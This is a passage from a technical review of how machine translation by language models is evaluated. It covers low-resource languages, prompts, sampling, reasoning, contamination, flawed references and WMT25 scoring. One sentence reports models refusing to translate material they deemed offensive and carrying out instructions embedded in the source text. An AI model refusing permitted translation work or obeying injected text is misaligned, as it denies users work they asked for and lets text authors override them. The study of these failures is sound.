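Vamvas and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. Language models may understand Romansh better than they can write it, or they may be able to write Romansh but not keep to one variety. German has a single dominant written standard, but Romansh has several written varieties. For example, "I didn't say that" is *Quei hai jeu buca detg* in Sursilvan and *Quai nun haja dit* in Vallader. When the prompt asked for Sutsilvan, the variety with the fewest speakers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's output scored 10.0 against the Sutsilvan reference and 27.2 against the one in Rumantsch Grischun, the variety that governments use.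 The systems at WMT25 that wrote formal Arabic instead of Egyptian made the same kind of mistake.

Choosing the wrong variety does not fully explain Gemini's lower scores. Even in Rumantsch Grischun, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.8, compared with 48.4 for the trained model. Gemini's Romansh was also poor training material. When the researchers trained NLLB-200 on Gemini's Romansh translations of German texts, it scored 26.3 into Romansh, lower than the 29.5 it scored without any generated text.

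Reference material in the prompt may narrow the gap. With half the Kalamang book, Llama 4 Maverick scored 54.0 into Kalamang and 46.4 into English, which were 95% and 90% of Tanzer's scores. A model that can look up every word depends less on having learned to write the language in training. However, the sentences were short, and Tanzer was not a fluent writer of Kalamang.

*Compensating for Data with Reasoning* (Frontull and Ströhle, 2025) tested translation into and out of Ladin, using example translations selected to cover together as much as possible of the sentence to be translated. Selecting examples this way helped considerably when models translated into Ladin, though the results remained limited. It made little difference when they translated out of Ladin, probably because the models already understood much of the text.

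Gemini's score for translating from Romansh is encouraging for someone who wants a German summary of a Romansh report. It is no reason to trust Gemini to write a letter in Sutsilvan, a variety of Romansh, because it doesn't measure translation into Romansh.

A model that translates well both into and out of a rare language may still be unable to do other tasks in it. A 2026 WMT task examined this for Upper and Lower Sorbian, which have about 30,000 and 7,000 native speakers. The organisers tested translation, question answering, spelling, grammar checking and mathematical reasoning. Every team had to start from the same two-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, so differences in model size cannot distort the comparison between tasks.

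## Experiments on prompts and model settings

In the Sorbian contest, the model is fixed and the task varies. Researchers can also keep the model, the task and the test texts the same, and change only the prompt or the settings. The model's ability in Czech or Hausa stays the same, so any change in its score comes from how the tester used it.

### Wording and context

*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with four zero-shot prompts that teams had used at WMT's 2024 contest. The best prompt for one model was sometimes the worst for another. GPT-4o-mini tended to do better with a prompt divided by headings, while other models often copied parts of that prompt into their answers. A plain "Translate the following text" worked best for EuroLLM and Qwen2.5 but made Gemini 2.0 Flash write in the wrong language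 more often. If a test uses only one of these prompts, the choice of prompt could therefore reverse the order of two similar models.

The researchers also added mistakes to the prompts, such as "Tranzlate dhiss". Most realistic mistakes mattered less than which of the original prompts was used. Even when an instruction was too garbled for a person to read, models often produced a valid translation, because the source text and language names were intact. When scores fell, it was usually because models added extra text around the translation rather than because they translated worse.

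The language of the prompt can also affect translation quality. When Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM in 2023 without example translations, they wrote the names of the languages in those languages instead of in English ("Français" for "French"). This raised the quality of translations out of English by 14 chrF points on average, mostly in languages with less training text. That is more than Llama 3 gained on a similar metric in low-resource languages when its size grew ninefold. With five examples in the prompt, the large differences between PaLM prompts disappeared, probably because the examples showed which language to write.

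Some prompts also describe the target language. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested this for Sylheti, spoken in north-eastern Bangladesh and neighbouring parts of India. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction between Sylheti and Bangla. With dialect guidance in the prompt, 12.6% to 13.8% of translations contained invented or inconsistent content, compared with typical rates of 15% to 17% for other prompts. If each rate is based on 400 sentences, its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the improvement for any one model could be due to chance. The improvement across all five models is stronger evidence that the guidance helped. With guidance, the models' rates were too close together to rank them.

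Style instructions are harder to study with a standard test set, which has one reference translation and usually one prompt. For its 2026 test suites, WMT (2026) let contributors attach a separate prompt to each source text. A contributor could submit the same letter twice, asking for a formal tone the first time and an informal tone the second, and compare the translations.

Most prompt experiments use sentences or short segments, so their results may not hold for whole documents. A document gives a model more context for choosing pronouns and terms, but also more chances to drop a paragraph or lose the layout, as small models often did at WMT25. A comparison of sentence and document input would need to count these failures separately to show whether the added context improved the translation.

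### Number and quality of examples

Early experiments with PaLM used five example translations in each prompt. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) compared random examples with examples similar to the sentence being translated. Similar examples had little advantage because they often came from noisy collections. Random examples from a small, carefully translated collection worked well, whatever their subject or style.

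Those tests covered only major languages. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,000 examples to translate from English into ten languages with very little training text, including Efik and Oro from Nigeria. They chose examples either at random or with BM25, a search formula that favours texts sharing rare words with the query. The table gives average chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

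| Examples in the prompt | Random | Chosen with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty well-chosen examples were as useful as 250 random ones. The subject of the examples mattered more here than it had for PaLM. Examples from the Bible helped less than examples from Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences.

Adding more examples also changed the order of the languages. Oro had the second-lowest score of the ten with five random examples (23.3) and the fourth-highest with 1,000 (42.9), while Mauritian Creole rose only from 58.3 to 60.8. A few-shot score can therefore depend as much on how quickly a model picks up a language from the prompt as on what it had learned in training.

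Gemini outperformed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B overall when translating into these languages, regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. For Efik, Gemma scored 19.8 with no examples and 29.3 with 250 chosen by BM25, while Gemini scored 33.5 with only five. The two open-weight models sometimes failed when the prompt held 500 or more examples, partly because they can process less text at once, so a comparison at 1,000 examples would exaggerate the gap between open-weight and closed models. The experiments cost more than $30,000, so few groups can check such results.

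### Temperature and repeated runs

Raising the temperature usually lowers the score of a single translation. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 1.3 to 1.6 COMET points for translation from Japanese, French and Bengali into English. The ranking of the original model and its two compressed versions did not change.

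Temperature 0 reduces variation between runs but does not remove it, as *M-GATE* (2026) explains. When two words have almost equal probabilities, a second run may pick a different one from the first. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, so *M-GATE* runs them at their default setting and marks their scores with an asterisk. Marked and unmarked scores therefore come from different settings. *M-GATE* runs the translation test only once because of the cost, so none of its translation scores has a measure of run-to-run variation.

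*On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured that variation by having 22 systems translate each sentence ten times at temperature 0.5. The systems' ranking depended on whether the researchers used the best, average or worst of the ten scores. In another test, of five systems with up to 50 translations per sentence, the worst translation largely determined the ranking.

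In a hypothetical example, Model A scores 80 on a sentence every time, while Model B scores 90 in nine runs and 20 in the tenth. B has the higher average, 83, but a much lower worst score. Someone who publishes translations without checking them might reasonably prefer A, yet B would score higher in a single run nine times out of ten.

Much of the variation between runs cancels out over a whole test set. Suppose a segment's score has a standard deviation of 10 points and segments vary independently. The average over 500 segments then has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{500} = 0.45$ points, and the difference between two such models' averages has a standard deviation of 0.63 points. A lead of half a point could easily disappear on a second run, but a lead of three points would be very unlikely to.

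### Choosing among several candidates

Variation helps when a system produces several translations and keeps the best. For English to German, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.0 was close to ideal for this, although it would be a poor choice for producing a single translation.

The difficulty is recognising the best candidate. The University of Amsterdam's team tested this for *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, using about 200 texts from the 2025 contest for English to Russian and about 200 for English to Chinese. For each text, they took eight translations that people had already scored, so a random pick would find the best one about 12.5% of the time. For English to Russian, learned metrics found it 11% to 17.5% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing the translations in pairs, found it about 36% of the time. For English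 to Chinese, Gemini found it only 20% of the time. Human annotators had agreed poorly on the Chinese translations, which limits how well any metric or model could match their scores.

Judges can also favour whichever translation comes first or second in the prompt. When the team swapped the order, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on about half of the Chinese pairs, compared with about 13% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

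The team's contest entry generated eight candidate translations with each of two models and used 142 comparisons to pick one, for a total of 158 requests per text. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that using a metric to choose among candidates inflates the scores from that metric and similar ones, so the metric's own score becomes unreliable.

### Reasoning before translating

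Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps greatly with mathematics. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests four of these models with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives average xCOMET scores out of 100 for translation from English into nine languages on WMT24++.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
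|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

All four models did better without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 moved from fourth place to third. In a table that mixed the settings, DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning could have ranked just ahead of Gemini with reasoning, by 78.7 to 78.6. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores most in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by 6.5 to 8.9 points each, and by less than a point in French and Russian. This unevenness may have a cause other than poorer translation, such as stray text in the answers.

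Rajaee and colleagues suggest that reasoning does not help because models work through the text in order and rarely reconsider a choice. They counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of reconsidering and found fewer than two per text on average, even in the model that used them most. This measure is crude because a model can compare two options without using either word.

To test whether a better reasoning procedure would improve translation, researchers trained Command A Reasoning on 28,000 examples of drafting a translation, correcting its meaning and then improving its style. The model's score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. But training on the same final translations without the reasoning steps raised it to 81.5, so most of the gain came from better examples of translation.

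Smaller models show a similar pattern. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen3 from English into ten languages on FLORES-200. Reasoning usually changed MetricX scores by less than half a point. BLEU sometimes favoured reasoning where MetricX did not, so whether reasoning seemed to help could depend on the metric. For Kazakh, reasoning also changed the order of the two largest models. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one with reasoning, by 8.87 to 9.54 on MetricX (lower is better), but lost to it without reasoning, by 8.84 to 8.39.

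The amount of reasoning matters little after the first few steps. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) varied the limit on reasoning for 11 open-weight models. Most general-purpose models improved slightly with about 100 tokens of reasoning and hardly any further with up to 2,000. Forcing models to continue by inserting the word "wait" when they were about to stop lowered 55 of 64 scores. Reasoning was more useful when models corrected their own drafts. Those with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally improved on the draft only if they could reason first.

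All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In Tencent's tests of late-2026 models, the benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the scoring method. Newer models may reason about translation more productively, or their answers may only look better to some judges. Human ratings of the same models with and without reasoning would help decide between these explanations.

### Failures of form

A model can translate a sentence correctly and still lose points because it adds a note, offers a second version or repeats the source. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 12 open-weight models 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs. A simple program flagged outputs that contained words typical of explanations or seemed to be in the wrong language. The table gives the percentage of outputs it flagged for eight of the models.

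| Model | Language names and text only | "Translate the following" | The same, plus "only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3 | 99.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.7 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6 | 28.1 | 9.1 |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3 | 27.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6 | 69.5 | 7.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 16.6 | 31.7 | 3.7 |
| Tower+ 72B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
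| Qwen3 4B | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

A few words in the prompt almost eliminated the problem in Gemma 3 and DeepSeek. Many models level off at 3% to 4%. Some of those cases may be false alarms, because a correct translation can contain a word such as "explanation".

How much an added comment lowers a translation's score depends on the metric. Suppose a perfect translation comes with a comment of the same length that shares no characters with the reference. Precision falls to 0.5 while recall stays at 1, so chrF falls from 100 to 83.3. BLEU falls to about 50 because it has no recall term. If 60% of a model's outputs contained such comments, its average chrF would drop by 10 points, which is as large as many differences between large and small models.

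Cleaning the outputs before scoring removes this penalty. With a strict prompt, cleaning should help weaker or older models most, because their outputs still contain the most unwanted text. With a loose prompt, the biggest gains could go to strong models such as Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek, which tend to add explanations, so cleaning does not always narrow the gap between weak and strong models.

Automatic cleaning also makes mistakes. The best method that Qian and Scherrer tested, a large Qwen model, recovered the exact text from only about half of their examples. Aya Expanse, in the same role, altered about 40% of translations that were already clean. A score calculated after cleaning partly reflects the cleaning model's wording. Removing every addition may not be desirable, since *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) points out that some explanations help readers as a human translator's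 would.

Cleaning doesn't help when an answer contains no usable translation. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of deliberately difficult texts, includes cases where models refused to translate material they treated as offensive, stopped before the end, or carried out an instruction in the source text instead of translating it. These failures are weak evidence of how well a model knows the target language, but a metric gives them the same low scores as bad translations.

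A model may write in the wrong language because it misread the instruction or because it can't write the language requested. With the strict prompt, T5Gemma still used the wrong language in 14.2% of cases. COMET scores can miss this failure. Schmidtová and colleagues note that COMET may give a high score to a Russian translation when the prompt asked for Ukrainian. Making the instruction clearer can help identify the cause. If the model then writes in the right language, it had misread the request. If it still writes Swahili when asked for Maasai, it may be unable to write Maasai.

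*FilBench* (2025), a set of tests for Filipino, examined 100 of GPT-4o's failures in tasks that required writing, including translation. It classed 47 as producing too much text, 34 as not following instructions and 19 as inventing content. GPT-4o may therefore be better at Filipino than its score suggests, although these failures would still be a problem for anyone who needs a usable translation.

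### The same prompt or each model's best prompt

Using the same prompt for every model is simple and easy to repeat, and no developer gains an advantage by spending more time on prompts. It measures how well each model translates when the prompt isn't adapted to it. That is the right measure for a company that wants to switch between models without rewriting its software, and for ordinary users, who seldom test several prompts.

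But any prompt favours some models over others. With "Translate the following", nearly every output from Gemma 3 27B contained extra text, so it would probably score below Qwen3 4B on an overlap metric, despite being almost seven times larger. With one more phrase in the prompt, the two models' outputs are equally free of extra text, and the score can reflect the quality of their translations. Using the same prompt for every model also puts specialised translation models such as TranslateGemma at a disadvantage if the wording differs from that used in their training.

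Using each model's best prompt comes closer to measuring what the model can do, which matters more for conclusions about cross-lingual generalisation. However, the score then depends on how many prompts the tester tried. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good for a model and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.9 points above the true value on average, while the score of a model tested with one prompt will not be inflated in this way. Testers can avoid this problem by trying the same number of prompts on every model and choosing the best ones on texts that are not used for the final scores.

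*ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test for a very large number of languages, used small trials in Spanish to choose prompts for its six models, on the reasoning that a model that could not do the task in Spanish would be unlikely to do it in a rarer language. This keeps the search small, but a prompt that works in Spanish may not be the best one for Quechua. PaLM's scores varied most with the prompt in languages with less training text, so a trial in Spanish would probably have missed most of that variation.

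A tester can also run every model with the same four or five prompts and publish all the scores. If one model leads with every prompt, its lead does not depend on the wording. If the ranking changes from prompt to prompt, each model's average score shows which translates better across varied prompts, and its highest score, checked on new texts, shows which translates better with a prompt chosen to suit it.

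## Experiments on the choice of test set

A model that scores highest with every prompt can still fall behind on other texts. On WMT24++, NLLB-200 beat DeepSeek-V3 on news but lost to it on fiction. Texts can also favour a model because they are too easy, they were in its training data, or their reference translations are poor or in the wrong variety of the language.

### Selecting difficult texts

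By 2024, WMT's texts had become so easy that they no longer separated the best systems. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) examined that year's human scores and found that the best system in each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100. In English to Spanish, the leading systems made hardly any errors.

The share of hard passages in a test set affects the measured gap between models. In a hypothetical example, Model A mistranslates 10% of hard passages and Model B 30%, and both get every easy passage right. If 5% of the passages in a test are hard, A gets 99.5% right and B 98.5%. If half are hard, they get 95% and 85%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 10, although neither model has changed. The larger gap is easier to distinguish from chance, but it exaggerates the difference that a user with ordinary texts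 would notice.

For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues selected hard texts in four steps.

1. They collected far more news, social media posts and speech than they needed. For speech, they found about 2,700 videos per language and took a short clip from each.
2. A model called Sentinel-src-25 predicted how well systems would translate each paragraph, using only the source text. Its developers had trained it on texts and human scores from earlier contests, including the one in 2024.
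3. They averaged the predictions for each document and kept the documents with the worst ones.
4. They read the remaining texts and removed any that were garbled.

For speech, they discarded 90% of the clips, then checked the rest by hand and discarded about two thirds of those. They had too little fiction to filter it this way.

Proietti and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model on the 2024 texts. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which, ignoring ties, is the share of text pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly. The model scored 0.18, so it ordered about 59% of pairs correctly. Ranking longer texts as harder scored 0.12, and GPT-4o's predictions scored 0.08. The highest possible score for a method that gives each text a single difficulty rating was 0.22, because a text that is hard for one system or target language may be easy for another.

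Weak predictions can still be useful for choosing a test set. When Proietti and colleagues used the model to pick subsets of the 2024 texts, average human scores were well below those for random subsets. The texts rated hardest included a sentence about football, "City get a nice easy draw at home", and the easiest included the single word "Washington".

The selection could also favour particular systems. The predictions matched the errors of the online service ONLINE-B more closely than average, and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro less closely. A test set chosen this way could therefore be unusually hard for ONLINE-B and unusually easy for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The difference may be due to chance. The analysis also did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best results in the 2025 contest.

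For most segments in that contest, at least one system produced a near-perfect translation, but the best system for a language often scored below 90. That left more room to distinguish the top systems than in 2024. The languages, annotators and kinds of text had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the choice of test set.

### Test suites for single problems

Another approach is to build a test suite, which is a set of texts focused on one known problem, such as idioms or word endings. In its 2026 call for test suites, WMT warned that serious flaws can become "hidden in the average". For example, if 2% of the passages in a general test contained an idiom and a model lost 40 points on each of them, its average would fall by only 0.8 points. A test made up entirely of such passages would show the full 40-point loss.

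A narrow test can reveal a lot. For Serbian at WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues counted the words each system wrote in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic. A few percent is normal because web addresses and some foreign names stay in Latin script.

| Model family | Smaller model, % of words in Latin script | Larger model, % of words in Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion parameters) | 85.8 | 2.0 |
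| TowerPlus (9 and 72 billion) | 69.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) | 22.4 | 2.2 |

In all three families, the larger model almost always used the right script and the smaller one often did not. Using the wrong script is a failure for a reader who needs Cyrillic, but it is little evidence of how good a model's Serbian is. A researcher who compared the systems' Cyrillic translations with their Latin ones found no major or systematic differences in quality.

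Slang can separate models in the same way, as the informal texts in Skorobogat and colleagues' round trips separated Gemini-3-Flash from Qwen3.5-397B.

Six research teams contributed test suites with 72,449 source segments to WMT25. The main English test had only 332, not counting a separate set of dialogues. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the suites showed that even the best systems still had trouble with non-standard input, complex sentences, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some language pairs. The 2026 programme on Machine Translate lists suites on Korean word structure, English and Icelandic syntax, multiword expressions, and refusals to translate, as well as a method for generating test slang.

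Each team scores its suite in its own way, so the results don't produce a single ranking. A suite also can't show how often a problem comes up in ordinary use. For 2026, WMT allowed contributors to write and score test items with language models as long as they said so and avoided introducing bias. That makes large suites easier to build, but a model could have an advantage on items it wrote.

### Test items in the training data

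A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. To measure this effect, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first removed any test item with a long match in the training data. Then they resumed training from a partly trained model, with test items from WMT's 2023 contest mixed in. They varied how many copies they added (1, 10 or 100), when they added them, and whether the model saw the source, the reference or both.

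Training on the source and reference together raised BLEU by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. On average, the increase was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Training on these translations might also have improved the models' translation in general, so Kocyigit and colleagues tested them on WMT's 2024 texts, which they had not added to the training data. The gains were up to 26 points larger on the 2023 texts than on the 2024 texts, so most of the increase in those cases came from training on the test itself. Training on only the source or only the reference had small and inconsistent effects.

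The timing of the copies also mattered. In one German-to-English test, the larger model's BLEU score reached about 70 just after it was trained on 100 copies of each item early in training, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Spreading the copies throughout training raised the final score most. This is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their training data.

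Adding test items raised scores more for translation out of English than into it. It made almost no difference for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The larger model's BLEU score for Yoruba to English was 1.4 without the test items and 1.3 with 100 copies of them.

Contamination can therefore look like an effect of model size or of cross-lingual generalisation. If two models were trained on the same leaked test, the larger one would probably gain more. If a test leaked in all its languages, scores would rise in the languages the model had already partly learned and stay low in the rest. The experiment used only one random starting point per model size, and results for each language pair varied between stages of training, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for individual pairs.

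FLORES is especially likely to appear in training data because it has been free to download for years. When Kocyigit and colleagues searched their training data, which came from public collections, they removed 900 of 3,036 FLORES items (30%). The three FLORES tests they used share the same English sentences, which come from Wikimedia sites, so many of the matches may have been on the English side alone. In their experiment, training on only one side of a pair had little effect.

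This shows that public training data contains FLORES text, but not how much that text raised any released model's scores. Developers may have filtered it out or trained on complete sets of translations. A leak could also affect Belebele scores, since Belebele's passages come from FLORES.

New texts avoid the problem only until developers train on them. Kocmi and colleagues published the WMT25 source texts, translations and human scores online, where anyone collecting training data can find them. A high score on those texts is therefore weaker evidence for a model trained in late 2026 than for one that took part in the contest. The contest's Japanese fiction was already old, dating from 1938 and 1942, although the Chinese reference translations were made for WMT25.

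New test sets can also become too easy, as the 2024 set did. The model that predicts difficulty learns from the errors of past systems, so it needs retraining as systems stop making those errors.

### Errors in FLORES+

FLORES's developers aimed for translations with a quality score of at least 90%. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had native speakers check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+ in four languages. Each sentence earned three points if it was correct, two if it had minor errors, one if it had major errors, and none if it had critical errors. The quality score is the percentage of possible points earned.

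| Language | Correct sentences | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40 |

In one English sentence, a politician said that "the photogenic Ma" was more style than substance. In the Japanese version, Ma looked better in photographs than in person. In another English sentence, police asked protesters to move because traffic was building up, but in the Jinghpaw version, people were told to organise the houses that were blocking the way.

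The scores are not strictly comparable with the 90% target, because FLORES's developers did not explain exactly how they calculated their scores. With a different formula, based on errors per word, Asante Twi reached 94% and the other three languages stayed below 90%. Each language had only one annotator, whose preferences could have affected the score. Many of the errors in South Azerbaijani, for example, concerned an invisible character that controls how letters join. The Jinghpaw result is much harder to explain by one person's preferences.

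Some problems came from the English originals. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing. It also has none for the season "spring", because the region where people speak it doesn't have four seasons. Annotators for Asante Twi and Jinghpaw also had to split long English sentences to make them read naturally. A test that starts from English therefore partly measures how well a model can discuss topics that speakers of the target language may seldom write about.

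Taguchi and colleagues then trained NLLB-200 further on Jinghpaw folktales and cultural narratives, dictionary examples and filtered web translations. The table gives BLEU scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

| Direction and model | Narratives | FLORES+ | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw to English, original | 2.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Jinghpaw to English, after training | 13.4 | 4.9 | 22.4 |
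| English to Jinghpaw, original | 4.2 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| English to Jinghpaw, after training | 12.8 | 3.6 | 23.0 |

FLORES+ ranked the original model first in both directions, and the other two tests ranked it second. Poor references could explain part of this difference for translation into Jinghpaw. For translation into English, the reference is the original English and the source is the flawed Jinghpaw sentence, so a model that faithfully translated the sentence about houses would score badly against a reference about traffic.

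The change in subject probably mattered too. The narrative test came from the same collection as most of the new training data, which gave the trained model an advantage. The dialogues came from a different book, so they are better evidence that the model improved, but there were only 222 of them.

Names can also add to a score without showing much knowledge of a language. Taguchi and colleagues made fake translations by copying the names from each English sentence and adding the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid BLEU's penalty for short outputs. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, these averaged 0.29 BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. They consider this a flaw in the benchmark, but such a small score could hardly change a ranking. The test doesn't measure how much names add to the score of a real translation, because the 50 extra words lowered the score.

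Better checks on references would help, but automatic checks are unreliable. At WMT25, Command A scored the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although human annotators ranked that reference well above every machine translation. According to WMT, any references for the 2026 texts are machine translations that people have corrected or that a program has selected and reviewed. An overlap metric could favour systems whose wording resembles the underlying machine translation.

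### Language varieties under one label

A good reference translation can still be in the wrong variety of a language. FLORES+ uses one language code for Tsonga, spoken in South Africa, and the closely related Xichangana of Mozambique, but its translations were only in the South African variety. It also had Malawian Chichewa but not Mozambican Nyanja. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (Ali, Mateus and Mangue, 2026) added translations in both Mozambican varieties and tested four systems on translation from Portuguese. The table gives scores in spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts pieces of words.

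| System | Tsonga | Xichangana | Chichewa | Mozambican Nyanja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 22.4 | 7.1 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.4 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 8.7 |
| NLLB-200 | 18.9 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| NLLB-200 trained on the Mozambican varieties | 17.5 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 17.9 |

The specially trained model came last in Tsonga and Chichewa but first in both Mozambican varieties. Anyone who used the older references to choose a system for Mozambique would have ruled out the model that scored best on Mozambican text.

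Google Translate and the original NLLB-200 have no separate setting for Xichangana, so Ali and colleagues scored the same outputs against both references. Changing only the reference lowered Google Translate's score by 15.3 points and NLLB-200's by 13.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.5 in Xichangana, even though it received separate instructions naming each variety.

Some of the drop comes from translations that a Mozambican reader would accept. Xichangana usually has "sv" where Tsonga has "sw", and an overlap metric counts a word with a different spelling as partly or wholly wrong. The Xichangana reference was also about 20% shorter, possibly because the two varieties divide words differently or because the translators left out details. Ratings by Xichangana speakers would show how much of the difference matters to them.

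### Averages over 30 and 200 languages

The choice of languages can change how models rank even if every text and reference translation is perfect. This invented example compares two models on the same test, first in 30 languages and then in 196. It groups the 196 languages by their share of the training data for XLM-R, an older multilingual model.

| Share of training data | Languages in the small test | Languages in the large test | Model A | Model B |
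|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 15 | 26 | 80 | 85 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 34 | 75 | 78 |
| less than 0.1% | 5 | 30 | 65 | 60 |
| none | 0 | 106 | 50 | 45 |
| Average, small test | | | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Average, large test | | | 60.6 | 58.3 |

Model B has the higher average on the small test, and Model A has the higher average on the large one. Both averages are correct, but the small test mainly compares the models in languages with plenty of training text, while more than half of the large test is in languages that were not in XLM-R's training data. Neither average accounts for how many people speak each language.

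Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, measured how the choice of test languages affects estimates of model accuracy. They used NLLB-200 to translate four tests of reasoning and language understanding into 198 languages, then ran XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101 on them. Compared with results from the full set, estimates based only on the original tests' languages were up to 4 percentage points too high for low-resource languages. For high-resource languages, the estimates were too low.

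Where human translations of the same questions existed, scores on the machine-translated versions put the languages in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Individual scores sometimes differed considerably. XLM-R scored 71% on the human version of an inference test in Urdu and 78% on the machine version, perhaps because machine translations use plainer language. On a story test in Burmese, Aya-101's score fell from 94% on the human version to 86% on the machine version.

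Poor translations may account for part of the 4 points. NLLB-200's chrF++ score was 52.5 in languages well represented in XLM-R's training data but 40.3 in languages absent from it, so the questions were probably translated worst in the languages the models handled worst. On the inference test, XLM-R's accuracy correlated with translation quality at 0.66 when the questions were machine-translated, but at only 0.11 when people had translated them.

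The choice of languages in a test set can change a model's average translation score by more than 18 points. On BOUQuET, Llama 3 70B scored 60.2 chrF++ when translating into high-resource languages and 14.3 when translating into languages with almost no translated text. Its average would be 37.3 on a test with equal numbers of both, and 55.6 on a test with nine high-resource languages for every one of the others.

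## Statistical and metric error in a single comparison

A ranking can be wrong even when the prompt, texts and languages are well chosen. The metric may favour translations that people would not (metric error), or one model may lead only because the test happened to contain sentences that suited it (sampling error). Adding sentences reduces sampling error but not metric error.

### WMT25's automatic ranking, step by step

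WMT25 gives a good measure of metric error, because the organisers ranked every system automatically before people judged some of the same translations. For most languages, Kocmi and colleagues combined three learned metrics and two LLM judges into the single score called AutoRank. If *x* is a system's average on one metric, its score on the common scale is

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{best} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

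AutoRank averages the five scaled scores, then rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a value equal to the number of systems.

The published scores for English to Egyptian Arabic, which had 37 systems, are enough to repeat the calculation for GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, the small specialised translation model.

| Metric | Median | 25th percentile | Best | Shy-hunyuan-MT, scaled | GPT-4.1, scaled |
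|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | −8.5 | −9.9 | −5.7 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| xCOMET | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.388 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| CometKiwi | 0.552 | 0.526 | 0.658 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 64.1 | 56.1 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Command A as judge | 67.7 | 58.7 | 80.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Mistral-7B, the weakest system, averaged −1.68. GPT-4.1's AutoRank is therefore 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.27)/(0.62 + 1.68), or 6.5, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's is 1.

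The organisers made two exceptions. For languages with no reference translation, they left out CometKiwi because MetricX and xCOMET also run without a reference in that case, which makes CometKiwi largely redundant. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used the chrF++ score alone instead of an average of several metrics.

### Differences from the human order

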